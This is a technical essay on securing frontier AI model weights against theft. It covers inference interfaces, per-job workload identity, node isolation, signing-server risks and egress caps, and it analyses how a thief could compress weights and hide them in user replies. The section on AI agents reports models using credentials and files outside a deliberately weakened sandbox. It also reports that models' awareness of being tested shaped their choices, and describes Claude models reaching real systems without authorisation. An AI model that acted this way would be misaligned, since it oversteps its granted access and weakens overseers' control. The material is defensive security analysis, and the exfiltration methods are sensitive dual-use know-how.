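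RAND also limits the number of people: 100 for interface B, 50 for interface C, and 20 who can make copies of the weights. Each authorized copy of the full weights needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unjustified or impossible. Good interfaces make this dispute matter somewhat less, because a researcher who can do a job through interface A doesn't need any of these more restricted kinds of access.

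The interface becomes more rigid at higher levels. At SL4 it moves into simple special-purpose hardware that cannot run arbitrary code. For production use at SL5, RAND proposes a new device modeled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that uses a cryptographic key without revealing it. The new device would hold the weights and offer only inference and limited fine-tuning. RAND knew of no existing implementation in 2024.

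Workload identity can also control how a job uses a model whose weights it cannot read. When the example cluster's evaluation job becomes a caller, it presents its SVID to the inference server instead of the weight store. The server's policy can then allow the job to submit text but deny it access to the two fine-tuning functions.

### Narrow interfaces modeled on safe proxies

Shah and colleagues recommend that applications reach a model only through a narrow interface, which the company hardens against break-ins and monitors for theft. They compare this to the safe proxies in Google's production systems. A safe proxy is a gateway that runs administrative commands on other machines, so that engineers never log in to those machines.

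In a case study by Google, the target machine accepts calls only from a proxy. An engineer who wants to stop a job sends the command to the proxy, which logs it and checks whether policy allows the engineer's group to run it. If the command is sensitive, the proxy waits until someone in a second group approves. Then it executes the command and returns the output. Google estimates that the wider program, which stops people from changing production systems by hand, could have prevented or mitigated about 13 percent of the outages it evaluated. That estimate is based on mistakes and may not apply to theft.

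Google acknowledges several drawbacks. Proxies cost money to run, and the policy can contain errors. If the proxy fails, nobody can work, so Google runs several copies. Users may resist it, and Google keeps an emergency route for direct connections. An attacker could also take over the proxy, which is a central machine. To reduce this risk, Google has the proxy carry out every request on behalf of the caller and never under a role of its own, so taking it over does not in itself confer high privileges.

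A model interface can't use that protection. Its callers have no right to read the weights, so the inference server has to read them under its own identity. This makes the server a deputy in Hardy's sense, with authority that its callers lack, and an attacker who takes it over can read the weights. One remedy is to split the server in two. The larger part accepts connections, checks identities and parses requests, but never holds the weights. The smaller part holds them and accepts only a simple, fixed format from the larger part. Most of the bugs that a stranger can reach are then probably in the part without the weights.

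Google prefers to give teams with predictable commands an interface with a small number of fixed methods, which is narrower than a safe proxy. Teams that can't predict which commands they will need use a proxy, which can run an unforeseen command once a second person approves it. A general command proxy would be risky for model weights, because the approver would have to recognize every command that could copy a file.

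### Work that doesn't fit behind an interface

Evaluation and data scoring jobs can usually be changed easily to call the model instead of reading its weights. This change is much harder for interpretability research, which studies how a model produces its answers. Such research works with activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes for each token, and often changes them or inspects the weights directly. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging and interpretability satisfies none of its three alternatives, because it gives the user full access to the weights.

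The volume of data is also an obstacle. A model with 100 layers, each producing 16,000 two-byte numbers per token (all assumed figures), generates 3.2 MB of activations per token. Saving them for 625,000 tokens, the length of a few long books, takes 2 TB. A researcher who exports activations in bulk therefore sends out as much data as a thief who takes the whole model. The practical solution is to run the analysis where the weights are, under interface B or C, and export only the results. RAND expects at least some interpretability research at SL5 to take place on an isolated network.

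Outside evaluators may also need more than text access to a model. Under the EU code in *AI Act Documents*, evaluation teams should have access to activations, gradients and logits where appropriate, and companies should consider the security risks of that access. A company that only lets evaluators send and receive text may protect its model well but prevent them from examining it properly.

A team that only wants to fine-tune the model on new examples can submit the examples and a few settings to a training service whose code it can't change. RAND's two fine-tuning functions go a little further by letting a researcher train something attached to the model's input or output, such as a learned prefix for every prompt. But they don't return gradients for the weights inside the model, so they are of little use to a researcher inventing a new way to update those weights. That researcher needs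 to change the training program itself, which can read the weights.

Shah and colleagues write that to limit the number of people who can access the weights on their own, companies need interfaces that support standard machine-learning workflows. Google's experience with its own servers suggests that this takes a lot of work. Google writes that removing direct human access requires extensive automation, new safe interfaces and a resilient approval system. A few teams that maintain low-level infrastructure at Google still get direct access to machines, with a colleague's approval, to debug the most complex problems. An AI company should probably expect similar exceptions and plan an isolated environment for them instead of leaving twelve standing permissions in place.

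### What callers can still extract

Even an interface that works as intended reveals something about the model. Shah and colleagues cite 2024 work by Carlini and colleagues showing that someone with access only to an inference interface can, over time, recover approximate weights or details of the model's design. This is easier if the interface returns logits, the model's scores for each possible next token. The model computes every set of scores by multiplying its last internal result by the same large matrix, so enough sets of scores reveal the shape of that matrix and much of its content. An interface that returns only the chosen token reveals far less per request. RAND's interface A permits either kind of output, so a company that adopts it still has to choose which to return.

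Callers can also train their own model on the model's answers, as in the distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT and other models. Shah and colleagues think a model's refusals might limit how well such a copy reproduces dangerous capabilities. Having jobs call the model instead of reading its weights does not address distillation, and may slightly increase the opportunity for it, because more jobs now have permission to send requests.

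So far, this section has considered callers who misuse an interface that works as designed. An attacker who controls the server behind the interface can encode the weights in its replies. The fine-tuning functions in interface A would then be much more dangerous than functions that return ordinary text. With a final layer of 16,000 two-byte numbers, each reply carries 32,000 bytes per token, whereas a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about two bytes. A company should therefore decide who may call a function partly by how much data the function returns.

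### How readers come back

A list of three readers can become inaccurate within months, probably most often because reusing an identity is convenient. An engineer in a hurry starts a new job under the fine-tuning job's identity because that identity already works. The store's list hasn't changed, but another job type can now read the weights. This reuse can be detected in the logs when containers with different image hashes use the same SPIFFE ID, or when the ID is used to read the weights while the scheduler is running no fine-tuning job. Registration entries with too few selectors produce the same result by accident, as with the "default" entry in Unit 42's example.

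Overly broad access is harder to spot when a policy uses wildcards. An entry such as `spiffe://lab.example/finetune/*` admits every job whose name begins that way, including jobs that nobody has written yet, so counting entries won't reveal how many job types the policy admits. An administrator has to run the policy against all 400 IDs and count how many it admits. Google's sample policy for a safe proxy includes an automatic test of a command that it should allow. A weight store also needs a test that tries the IDs of the caller jobs and raises an alarm if the policy admits any of them.

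Forgotten copies bypass the list. At SL2, RAND allows untracked copies inside the company's network if they all get the same protection. At SL3, the weights may sit only in a few centrally managed places, and researchers cannot freely make another copy. RAND warns that thieves can take the weights from a less secure copy even if everything else is comprehensively protected. Wan and colleagues mention that ByteDance's engineers could choose where to save checkpoints, including local disks for debugging. Copies in such places tend to remain after they are needed. Forgotten copies also undermine other defenses. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a 2024 survey, points out that limiting the rate of outgoing data works only if the limit covers every location that stores the weights.

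The EU code in *AI Act Documents* calls for a secure internal registry of every device and location that holds the weights, with alerts when someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage. A registry is useful only if someone compares it with what is on the disks. Searching for 2 TB files would miss many copies. RAND notes that models work decently with only 4 bits per weight, which would shrink the example model to 500 GB.

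The most serious failure is letting people submit jobs under any identity they choose. In Kubernetes, someone who can create containers in a namespace can generally run them under any service account in that namespace. If 40 engineers can launch a job as a reader, an attacker can take over any one of their accounts instead of finding a bug in a reader. If each account has a 0.5 percent chance of being taken over in a year, the same formula gives an 18 percent chance of losing at least one, compared with 1.2 percent for the twelve readers. The count of such accounts should also include automated services that launch jobs for other people.

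A company can fix this by treating permission to launch or change a reader as permission to read the weights. Few accounts should have it, and each launch should need a second person's approval, so that one stolen account isn't enough. Google requires peer review of both code and job configurations for most of its production jobs. A company can easily check its own cluster by using an ordinary engineer's account to submit a harmless job under a reader's identity. If the job starts, there are many more readers than the list shows.

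## How much job identity raises an attacker's cost

Besides limiting how many jobs can read the weights, job identity may make the weights harder to steal. An attacker who wants the example cluster's 2 TB file could otherwise buy a leaked password and use it months later from any machine that can reach the weight store. Job identity requires a credential that belongs to one of the twelve reader jobs and expires within the hour. A certificate copied as it crosses the network is useless without the matching private key, so the attacker probably has to run code inside a reader job, and keep it running there to steal later versions of the model. The store's log and its list of IDs also help the company notice a theft and cut off the job type responsible.

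These obstacles apply to an attacker who has copied a reader's credential and works from another machine. An attacker who already controls code inside a reader job faces very few of them.

### How long a stolen credential works

A short credential lifetime helps most when the thief is slow to use the credential. Suppose a credential lasts for time *L*, and a thief copies it at a random moment in that time and first uses it after a delay *d*. The chance that it still works is 1 − *d*/*L*, or zero if *d* is longer than *L*. The table applies this formula to SPIRE's default lifetimes and to a password that the company changes once a year.

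| Delay before first use | Five-minute token | One-hour certificate | Yearly password |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 97% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 1 minute | 80% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 30 minutes | 0% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 1 day | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |

The thief's real chances are somewhat better because, as Vega explains, SPIRE replaces a job's keys before they expire. The job therefore rarely holds a credential that is about to run out.

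Many attackers are slow to use the credentials they steal. Malware like the LiteLLM credential stealer gathers every secret it can find, and then somebody has to sort through them or sell them. A day later the SPIFFE credentials no longer work, while a password changed yearly almost certainly still does. But an attacker who expects short lifetimes can write malware that uses each credential as soon as it finds one. With a ten-second delay, even the five-minute token works 97 percent of the time.

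A certificate's expiry may not end a download already in progress, because in mutual TLS the two sides normally check certificates only when they open a connection. A store could close each connection when its certificate expires and make the job reconnect with a new one. With five-minute certificates, a thief downloading at 10 gigabits per second would then get at most 375 GB, or about a fifth of the weights, from each stolen certificate.

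Very short certificate lifetimes make the cluster more dependent on the SPIRE server. Cappos, Gilman and colleagues, in *Scrutinizing SPIRE to Sensibly Strengthen SPIFFE Security (Part One)*, point out that a service must refuse callers it cannot verify, so an attack that takes the identity system offline can also stop other services from working. Engineers have some time to repair the server before jobs start to fail if certificates last an hour, but almost none if they last five minutes. Vega notes that administrators can set the lifetime separately for each identity, so a company could shorten it for the twelve readers only.

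Since a reader usually loads the weights only once, when it starts, the store could also accept the reader's ID only during the job's first hour, checking the job's start time with the scheduler. It would then refuse a certificate that a thief copied on the third day of a week-long run.

### Tokens, certificates and private keys

SPIFFE's tokens are easier to reuse than its certificates because they are bearer credentials, which a service accepts from whoever presents them. Any proxy that decrypts the traffic can copy a token, and so can anyone who reads a log file that contains one. Each token names the service it is meant for, which limits the damage somewhat, since the weight store should refuse a token meant for the logging service.

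A job that authenticates with a certificate never sends its private key. It uses the key to sign data specific to the connection, and the store checks the signature against the public key in the certificate. Someone who records the exchange gets the certificate, which is not secret, and a signature that isn't valid for any other connection. Vega mentions that tokens are sometimes the only option, for instance when a load balancer sits between two services. A company can avoid this for the weight store by letting readers connect to it directly and refusing tokens.

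A certificate is tied to a private key, but the default setup doesn't tie that key to a machine. The SPIRE agent generates the key on the node, so the key never crosses the network, but the job then holds it in memory. Malicious code in the job can copy the key and the certificate, which are tiny, and send them elsewhere. In Vega's words, "an attacker can impersonate that workload" with a stolen key. The attacker can do so until the certificate expires, as with a stolen token.

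A company can make a copied key less useful by having the store accept a reader's ID only from the network addresses of nodes that run readers. The thief then needs access to one of those nodes as well as the key. A stronger measure is to keep the key in a security chip that signs data on request and never reveals the key. A proxy running beside the job can do something similar in software. Cappos and colleagues report that many applications already use SPIFFE through such a proxy. They treat the proxy and the application as a single workload because the two generally share a security boundary.

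Protecting the key forces an attacker to work from inside the job, but a poisoned library is already there. Even if it cannot copy the key out of the chip or the proxy, it can still request a signature and open a connection to the store as the reader.

### An attacker inside a reader job

The table compares what each benefit is worth against the two attackers.

| Benefit of job identity | Against a credential thief | Against an attacker inside a reader | Does it survive? |
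|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials expire quickly | Strong against a slow thief, weak against an automated one | The job keeps renewing its credential | No |
| Certificates need a private key | Stops anyone who copies only the certificate | Code in the job can use the key | No |
| The attacker must run code in a reader | A high cost if the store also checks where requests come from | The attacker has already paid it | Only as a cost of staying |
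| The store logs each read by job | A read from a strange address or at a strange time stands out | The read is the job's own and looks normal | For later investigation |
| An administrator can revoke one job type | Blocks new connections | Blocks new reads but not use of the copy in memory | For future versions of the model |

Job identity makes it much easier to get an attacker out of the cluster. Suppose an attacker exploits a bug in a running inference server, and engineers notice odd behavior and restart the server from a clean, corrected image. If the server had held a shared password, the attacker could have copied it and continued to read the weights from elsewhere. With job identity, a copied certificate works for at most another hour, and then the attacker has to break in again. Job identity helps less if the malicious code is part of the image, because the scheduler then starts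 that code again with every new copy of the job.

The attacker's goal also matters. An attacker who wants a steady supply of new checkpoints has to stay in the cluster for months and risk discovery throughout, while one who wants a single finished model needs to get 2 TB out only once. For the second attacker, most of the remaining difficulty is moving the data unnoticed, and job identity has no effect on the size of the file.

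### Logging and revoking by job

Comparing the store's log with the scheduler's records can expose a credential thief as well as an engineer who reuses an identity. If a process uses the fine-tuning job's ID to read the weights from a node where the scheduler has placed no such job, somebody has probably stolen a credential. The company can raise this alarm without a statistical model of normal behavior.

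The comparison does not detect an attacker inside the job, but the log becomes useful once the company has another reason for suspicion. Suppose a security firm announces that a version of a library was malicious. The company can look up which images contained it, which SPIFFE IDs those images ran under, and which weights those IDs read while the bad version was in use. It might find that two of the twelve readers had the library and only one of them loaded the newest model. With a shared password, the company might have to assume that every model was exposed.

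An administrator can revoke a job's access in several ways, which take effect at different speeds. Deleting the job's registration entry stops SPIRE from renewing its certificate, but the current certificate remains valid until it expires, which may take most of an hour. Removing the job's ID from the weight store's list blocks new connections immediately, but the administrator also has to close any that are already open. None of these steps removes weights that the job has already loaded into memory, so if an attacker is inside the job, the administrator has to stop the job and cut its network connections.

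Revocation also affects uncompromised copies of the same job. If 300 copies of the public inference server share one SPIFFE ID and an attacker controls one of them, removing the ID prevents all 300 from reloading the weights. A company might hesitate to do this on weak evidence, which would give the attacker time. Finer identities make the decision easier. A registration entry can tie an identity to the agent on a single node, as Vega describes, so the company could give the servers on each node their own ID and revoke only the ID of the suspicious node. The store's list would then need many more entries, and a program would have to maintain it.

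### What an attacker gains from controlling a node

The comparison so far assumes that each job can obtain only its own credential. Unit 42 showed in September 2026 that an attacker with root access to a node, meaning full administrative control of its operating system, can also obtain the identities of other jobs on that node. Unit 42 advises companies to treat a compromised node as a compromise of every identity available to it. It had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

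The attack requires root access, which is hard to get. Code in an ordinary container doesn't have it, and an attacker generally needs a bug in the operating system, a badly configured container or an administrator's account. The finding also applies beyond SPIRE, because an agent has to learn from the operating system which process is calling it, and an attacker with root controls the operating system. Unit 42 therefore describes trust in the node as a core assumption of every machine-identity system.

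The finding adds little if a reader is running on the node, because someone with root can normally read the weights from the reader's memory unless special hardware isolates that memory. The finding matters more on nodes where no reader is running, because the agent caches identities for every job it is allowed to host. If an administrator has registered the fine-tuning job to run anywhere in the cluster, every node's agent may hold that job's identity, including the agent on a node that has only run graph-plotting jobs.

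Sharing nodes therefore undoes much of the benefit of having few readers. Suppose each of the twelve reader types shares its node with nine caller types, and no caller type appears twice. An attacker can then reach a node that holds a reader's identity by breaking into any of 120 job types, instead of 12. An attacker who starts from a caller job still has to gain root. If every agent in the cluster holds the readers' identities, the number is 400 again.

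Reader jobs need their own nodes, and this takes two changes. First, the scheduler has to keep caller jobs off the reader nodes, which Kubernetes can do by marking those nodes as reserved. Second, the readers' registration entries have to name only the reserved nodes as parents. Without the second change, agents on every other node may still receive the readers' credentials.

If the cluster holds several models, it may also be worth separating jobs that read different models. A job that can read last year's model should not share a node with one that can read the unreleased model, because an attacker with root on that node would gain both identities.

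Reserving nodes leaves some capacity unused, probably a little for training runs, which tend to fill whole machines anyway, and more for small jobs such as format conversion. Reserved nodes still run programs that the company installs everywhere, such as monitoring tools and storage drivers, and many of these run as root. An attacker who poisons a monitoring tool could take over the reader nodes without touching a reader job. Such tools belong in the inventory of readers even though they never request the weights from the store. Unit 42 recommends restricting root access, prohibiting containers with special privileges or host access, and relying less on weak selectors.

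Attackers don't always need root to reach other jobs' secrets. The security company Mandiant found a flaw in some clusters on Microsoft's Azure Kubernetes Service that let an attacker with code in one container read every secret in the cluster, even if the container didn't run as root or have access to the host's network. The container could reach credentials meant for setting up the node, which gave access to far more than any one job needed. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. A company that had stored the weight store's password as a Kubernetes secret would have exposed it to every container in an affected cluster. SPIRE's agent delivers certificates directly to each job, so the readers' certificates would normally not have been exposed, but the SPIRE server's keys might have been if somebody had stored them as Kubernetes secrets too.

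### The signing server

An attacker who controls the SPIRE server can issue a certificate with a reader's identity to any machine, and the weight store cannot distinguish it from a genuine one. The SPIFFE project recognized this risk by 2018, when Cappos, Gilman and colleagues ranked the threats to SPIRE version 0.6.1 in *Scrutinizing SPIRE to Sensibly Strengthen SPIFFE Security (Part Two)*. The analysis, which the project's website republished in 2020, describes old software, but the position of the signing server has not changed much.

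The participants listed combinations of attack type, victim and starting point, along with the capability an attacker would need for each, such as a way to break out of a container. Each participant scored how harmful and how likely the attacks were, and the group multiplied the median harm score by the median likelihood score. Nine of the ten highest-ranked attacks needed no special capability, because they followed from SPIRE's design. In the top four, the server itself was the attacker, stealing or misrepresenting identities. The tenth was an attempt to overload the server.

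The participants considered protecting the server's signing key more carefully but concluded that this would not help much. Cappos and colleagues wrote that it doesn't matter whether the key is safe as long as an attacker on the server can get things signed. The same reasoning applies to a reader job whose key sits in a security chip. The participants also considered splitting the signing operation among several machines but judged it too complex for the benefit. The benefit is larger for a company protecting a frontier model, so splitting the operation could well be worth the complexity there.

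These scores are expert judgments of relative risk, and the participants declined to estimate how often attacks would occur. The ranking also omits the attacker inside a reader job. The security goal was for a service to receive an identity if and only if someone has authorized it, and a poisoned fine-tuning job that receives the fine-tuning identity still meets that goal.

A company can rely less on the main signing server by giving the readers their own trust domain. A small, separate SPIRE server would sign identities for the twelve readers, and the weight store would trust only that server's keys. An attacker who took over the server for the other 388 job types could impersonate any of those jobs but none of the readers. Vega similarly recommends several small trust domains over one large one, because a compromised signing authority affects only its own domain.

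Some less obvious targets give an attacker the same power. Vega warns that someone who gets into the SPIRE server's database can register jobs of their own or add their own public keys to the set that services trust. An attacker who changes the weight store's copy of those keys can invent identities that the store will accept. Anyone with permission to write registration entries can assign a reader's ID to a job of their choice. The company should guard all three as closely as it guards the weights.

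### The cheapest remaining route

A sensible attacker takes the cheapest route available, so the cost of stealing the weights is the minimum over all routes:

*C* = min(*C*₁, *C*₂, …, *Cₙ*).

Making one route harder helps only until another becomes the easiest. The table gives invented estimates, for the example cluster, of the days of skilled work needed to gain access to the weights. The estimates exclude the work of exfiltrating them.

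| Route to the weights | Assumed cost | What removes the route or makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Break into any job and use the shared password | 5 days | Job identity |
| Take over an account that can launch a reader | 15 days | A second person's approval |
| Break into a caller job, then gain root on a node that holds a reader's identity | 25 days | Separate nodes for readers |
| Break into a reader job | 60 days | Smaller readers with less outside code |
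| Take over the signing server | 90 days | A separate, well-guarded server for readers |

Job identity alone triples the effort an attacker needs here, from 5 days to 15. Requiring approval for launches raises it to 25 days, and separate nodes raise it to 60. At that point the easiest route is to break into a reader job, so further work on credentials doesn't add to the attacker's effort. The money would be better spent securing the code inside the readers or limiting what can leave them. Under different assumptions about effort, the order of the steps would change, but any cluster whose readers accept outside code or requests will reach this limit at some point.

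Sixty days of skilled work would probably deter an opportunist but is unlikely to deter an intelligence agency that has made the theft a priority.

AI is also making it easier to find vulnerabilities. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities in a company benchmark. An engineer at Mozilla said that it roughly doubled the results of the previous version, Mythos 5.1, when searching Firefox for bugs. Anthropic restricts direct access to Mythos, and defenders can use the same abilities to fix their readers first. Still, an estimate of an attacker's effort based on how long human experts used to take to find a bug may be badly out of date. Finding bugs faster makes it easier to break into a reader or gain root on a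 node, but it doesn't change when a credential expires.

### Evidence from AI agents and what is still missing

Anthropic has also measured how often its models use access that nobody gave them. In tests it reported in November 2026, models worked in a sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent, and the older Mythos 5 in 39 percent.

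These figures are a good reason not to leave broad credentials where an agent can find them. Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in almost two of every five scenarios, and even the improved rate could matter at scale. If the rate in ordinary work were a thousand times lower than 3.1 percent, a company's agents carrying out a million tasks a day would still use an outside credential or file about 31 times a day. Each of those uses could expose the weights if the agents had found the shared password to the weight store, whereas the store would refuse the plotting job's certificate.

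Workload identity can also make a powerful credential easier for an AI agent to get. If a company lets the agent run commands inside a reader's container, the agent can request the reader's identity without finding or stealing a credential. Running the commands in a caller job avoids this, as long as that job's node holds no reader's identity.

The percentages don't show how often agents misuse credentials in real work, because Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and the figures combine credentials with files. They also don't count every way of escaping the sandbox. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, describes the results as a lower tendency to escape, but a model could escape through a software bug without using anyone's credential.

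Mythos 5.2 may also have behaved well partly because it suspected a test. Pogorelec reports that it voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a separate set of behavioral audits. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior, so nobody can simply correct the 3.1 percent for it.

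The fall from 39 percent to 3.1 percent came from a change of model, so it doesn't show the effect of narrowing credentials while keeping the same model. Unit 42 and Mandiant demonstrated that particular attacks work but didn't measure how often attackers succeed with them, and the SPIRE ranking is based on judgment. It is therefore uncertain whether per-job identity doubles the effort needed to steal weights or multiplies it by a hundred.

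A company could roughly estimate how much job identity slows attackers on its own cluster by hiring red teams, testers who play the part of attackers. Several teams would start with code in the plotting job and try to read a worthless 2 TB file that stands in for the weights. Half would face a shared password and half per-job identities, and the company would compare how many hours they needed. It would then repeat the test with teams that start inside a reader job. If the argument here is right, job identity should slow the first teams considerably and make almost no difference to the second.

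## Limiting how much data can leave

An attacker who controls a reader job still has to get the 2 TB of weights out of the cluster. An egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a protected environment in a given time, makes this slow. Because the cap counts bytes regardless of which job sends them, it applies equally to a poisoned library, a thief with a copied certificate and an attacker who has taken over the signing server. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB by any method.

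Caps on outbound data suit model weights because the weights are much larger than most of what a cluster needs to send out. A 500-word answer takes up about 3 KB, so 2 TB of weights takes up as much space as more than 600 million such answers.

Suppose the example cluster can send out at most 10 GB a day. A thief then needs at least 200 days to move the weights out. If the company has a 1 percent chance of detecting the theft each day, the thief finishes undetected with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13 percent. Compressing the weights by a factor of 16 first would cut the time to 12.5 days and raise the thief's chance of success to 88 percent. Compressing them by a factor of 100 would cut it to 2 days and raise the chance to 98 percent. The value of a cap therefore depends on how low the company can set it and how small the thief can make the weights.

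### Choosing and enforcing a cap

The company first has to find every route by which data leaves the machines that hold the weights. Replies to users and ordinary internet connections are easy to find, but logs, backups, engineers' remote sessions, requests to software repositories, and crash reports that contain a copy of a program's memory are easier to miss. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that introducing caps on outgoing data forced the company to learn how data leaves its internal systems, which also helped it detect attacks. Routes that another organization controls are even harder to track. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems after a misconfigured evaluation environment at a third party let them reach the internet.

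The next step is to measure how much data each route legitimately carries. Suppose 200,000 people use the example cluster's model each day and each receives ten pages of text, or 30 KB, for a total of 6 GB. If logs and measurements add 1.5 GB, the normal daily total is 7.5 GB, and a cap of 10 GB leaves some room for busy days. The limiter can allow short bursts as long as the day's total stays under the cap.

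Prompts and training data travel inward, so they don't count toward the cap. But downloading them sends some data out, because TCP, the usual internet protocol for reliable transfers, requires the receiving machine to confirm what has arrived. It typically sends a 40-byte message for every two packets of about 1,500 bytes each, so downloading 10 TB a day could add more than 100 GB of outgoing traffic a day. The company can avoid this by having a machine outside the boundary handle the download and pass the data inward over a link that physically carries data in only one direction.

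The cap has to cover the total from all machines. If each of 300 copies of the inference server had its own allowance of 10 GB a day, an attacker who controlled them all could send out 3 TB a day, more than the whole weights file.

The limiter also has to be outside the attacker's control. If it runs on the reader's node, an attacker with root access to that node can switch it off. A gateway at the boundary is better, and a physical limit is better still. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes a strict version. The outgoing cables would be physically unable to carry more than a low rate of data. Splitters would copy the signal in the fiber to several independent monitors, some made from unusual hardware so that a single backdoor could not disable them all. The building would have one entrance,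 and guards would search everyone who left, because someone could carry data out on a disk.

Finally, the company needs alerts well below the cap. In the example, it might set one at 8 GB for the total and another at 2 GB for the logs. Without the second, a thief could hide a large increase in the logs on a day when few people used the model. Job identity helps here because a gateway that can identify which job opened each connection can report that the fine-tuning job has sent 2 GB when it normally sends 5 MB. An attacker who forges identities can confuse this accounting but can't send more than the cap allows.

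Alerts also reduce how much of the cap a careful thief can use. Taking the full 10 GB a day would displace nearly every reply, and users would notice within minutes. A thief who wants to keep the service working can use only the 2.5 GB a day between normal traffic and the cap, plus whatever they can hide inside the replies. At 2.5 GB a day, stealing weights compressed 16 times takes 50 days instead of 12.5.

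### How small an attacker can make the weights

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) studies compression for theft rather than for cheaper inference. In its scenario, an attacker has already broken into an inference server and can read the unencrypted weights, but cannot enter the building and copy them to a disk. The company provides only as much bandwidth as its users need and inspects outgoing traffic for unexpected formats. The attacker therefore creates fake user accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the replies sent to those accounts. The attack fails if the company detects it before the last piece is out.

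The number of days the theft takes is

*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*).

*M* is the size of the weights in bits, *E* is the number of bits sent to each user per day, *N* is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and *s* is the share of each reply that can carry hidden data. The compression term *c* is the fraction of the original size that remains, so weights compressed by a factor of 32 have *c* = 1/32. The paper calls *c* a "multiplicative reduction in model size", which a reader could take to mean *c* = 32, but then compression would slow the theft in the formula. If the daily chance of detection is *p*, the attacker succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ.

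Brown and colleagues estimated these terms for a company with 100 million daily users and a model of 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each. They assumed the attacker could control at most 0.2 percent of the accounts, or 200,000, and hide data in at most a tenth of each reply. They set *c* to 1/32 and *p* to 0.1 percent. With these estimates, the formula gives the following results.

| What each user receives per day | Time, uncompressed | Thief's success | Time, compressed 32 times | Thief's success |
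|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.4 hours | over 99.9% |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | over 99.9% | 7 minutes | over 99.9% |

Allowing each user one image per day shortens the time needed to steal the weights more than 32-fold compression does, because the image is 50 times the size of the text. A company that offers images or video should therefore generate them on machines that hold no language-model weights, and limit how much data can pass between those machines and the language model. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the servers in this way.

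The times are the shortest possible under these assumptions, because the number of accounts and the hidden share are both upper estimates. The success rates are less reliable, because the model uses the same daily chance of detection however much data the attacker sends. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that more activity might be easier to detect.

The paper's compression method divides each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a short list of typical groups. It then compresses the remaining errors in the same way, one to four times. This damages the model, so the thief has to repair it after the theft with further training. A thief can accept a slow and costly recovery, whereas a company that compresses a model to serve it cheaply needs the result to run fast.

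The researchers tested the whole procedure on two of Alibaba's small models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25 percent. The last column of the table applies each level of compression to the example cluster's trillion weights and its cap of 10 GB a day.

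| Model and original accuracy | Bits per weight | Compression from 16 bits | Accuracy after repair | Points lost | Example theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, 56.5% | 2.03 | 7.9 times | 55.5% | 1.0 | 254 GB, 25 days |
| | 1.15 | 13.9 times | 54.9% | 1.6 | 144 GB, 14 days |
| | 0.58 | 27.6 times | 48.4% | 8.1 | 73 GB, 7 days |
| Qwen2-7B, 70.5% | 3.01 | 5.3 times | 65.5% | 5.0 | 376 GB, 38 days |
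| | 2.26 | 7.1 times | 61.2% | 9.3 | 283 GB, 28 days |
| | 1.5 | 10.7 times | 48.5% | 22.0 | 188 GB, 19 days |

Brown and colleagues describe the result at 1.15 bits as 16-fold compression without a loss of performance. Going from 16 bits to 1.15 is actually a 13.9-fold reduction, but the difference adds only about two days to the theft in the example. A more important problem is that accuracy on a multiple-choice test understates the damage. On ordinary web text, the model's average prediction error (its log loss) rose from 3.28 to 3.69, equivalent to choosing among 40 equally likely next tokens instead of 27.

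The larger model also did much worse, losing 22 points at a milder level of compression. This may be because the researchers repaired it with only 50 million tokens of training text, compared with a billion for the smaller one. A real thief would probably use more. A billion tokens is about 0.014 percent of the 7 trillion on which Alibaba trained Qwen2, so the repair takes little compute compared with training a model from scratch. The repair alone can't explain the recovered ability, because a model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same training.

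The claim of compression up to 100 times has much weaker support. In an earlier workshop version of the research, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, Brown and Mazeika claimed only "up to" 16 times. The higher figure relies on Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, which the researchers compressed 160 times, to 0.1 bits per weight. They found that the compressed weights were numerically close to the originals, but they did not repair the model or test whether it could still answer questions. A small numerical error can be misleading because, if the original weights are small, setting them all to zero would also give a small error.

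Still, larger models may well be easier to compress. In the Pythia family of models, numerical error fell as the models grew, and frontier models are much larger than any that Brown and colleagues tested, so a company can't safely assume that 14-fold compression is the limit. A thief could also take a badly damaged copy now and repair it later, when better methods are available.

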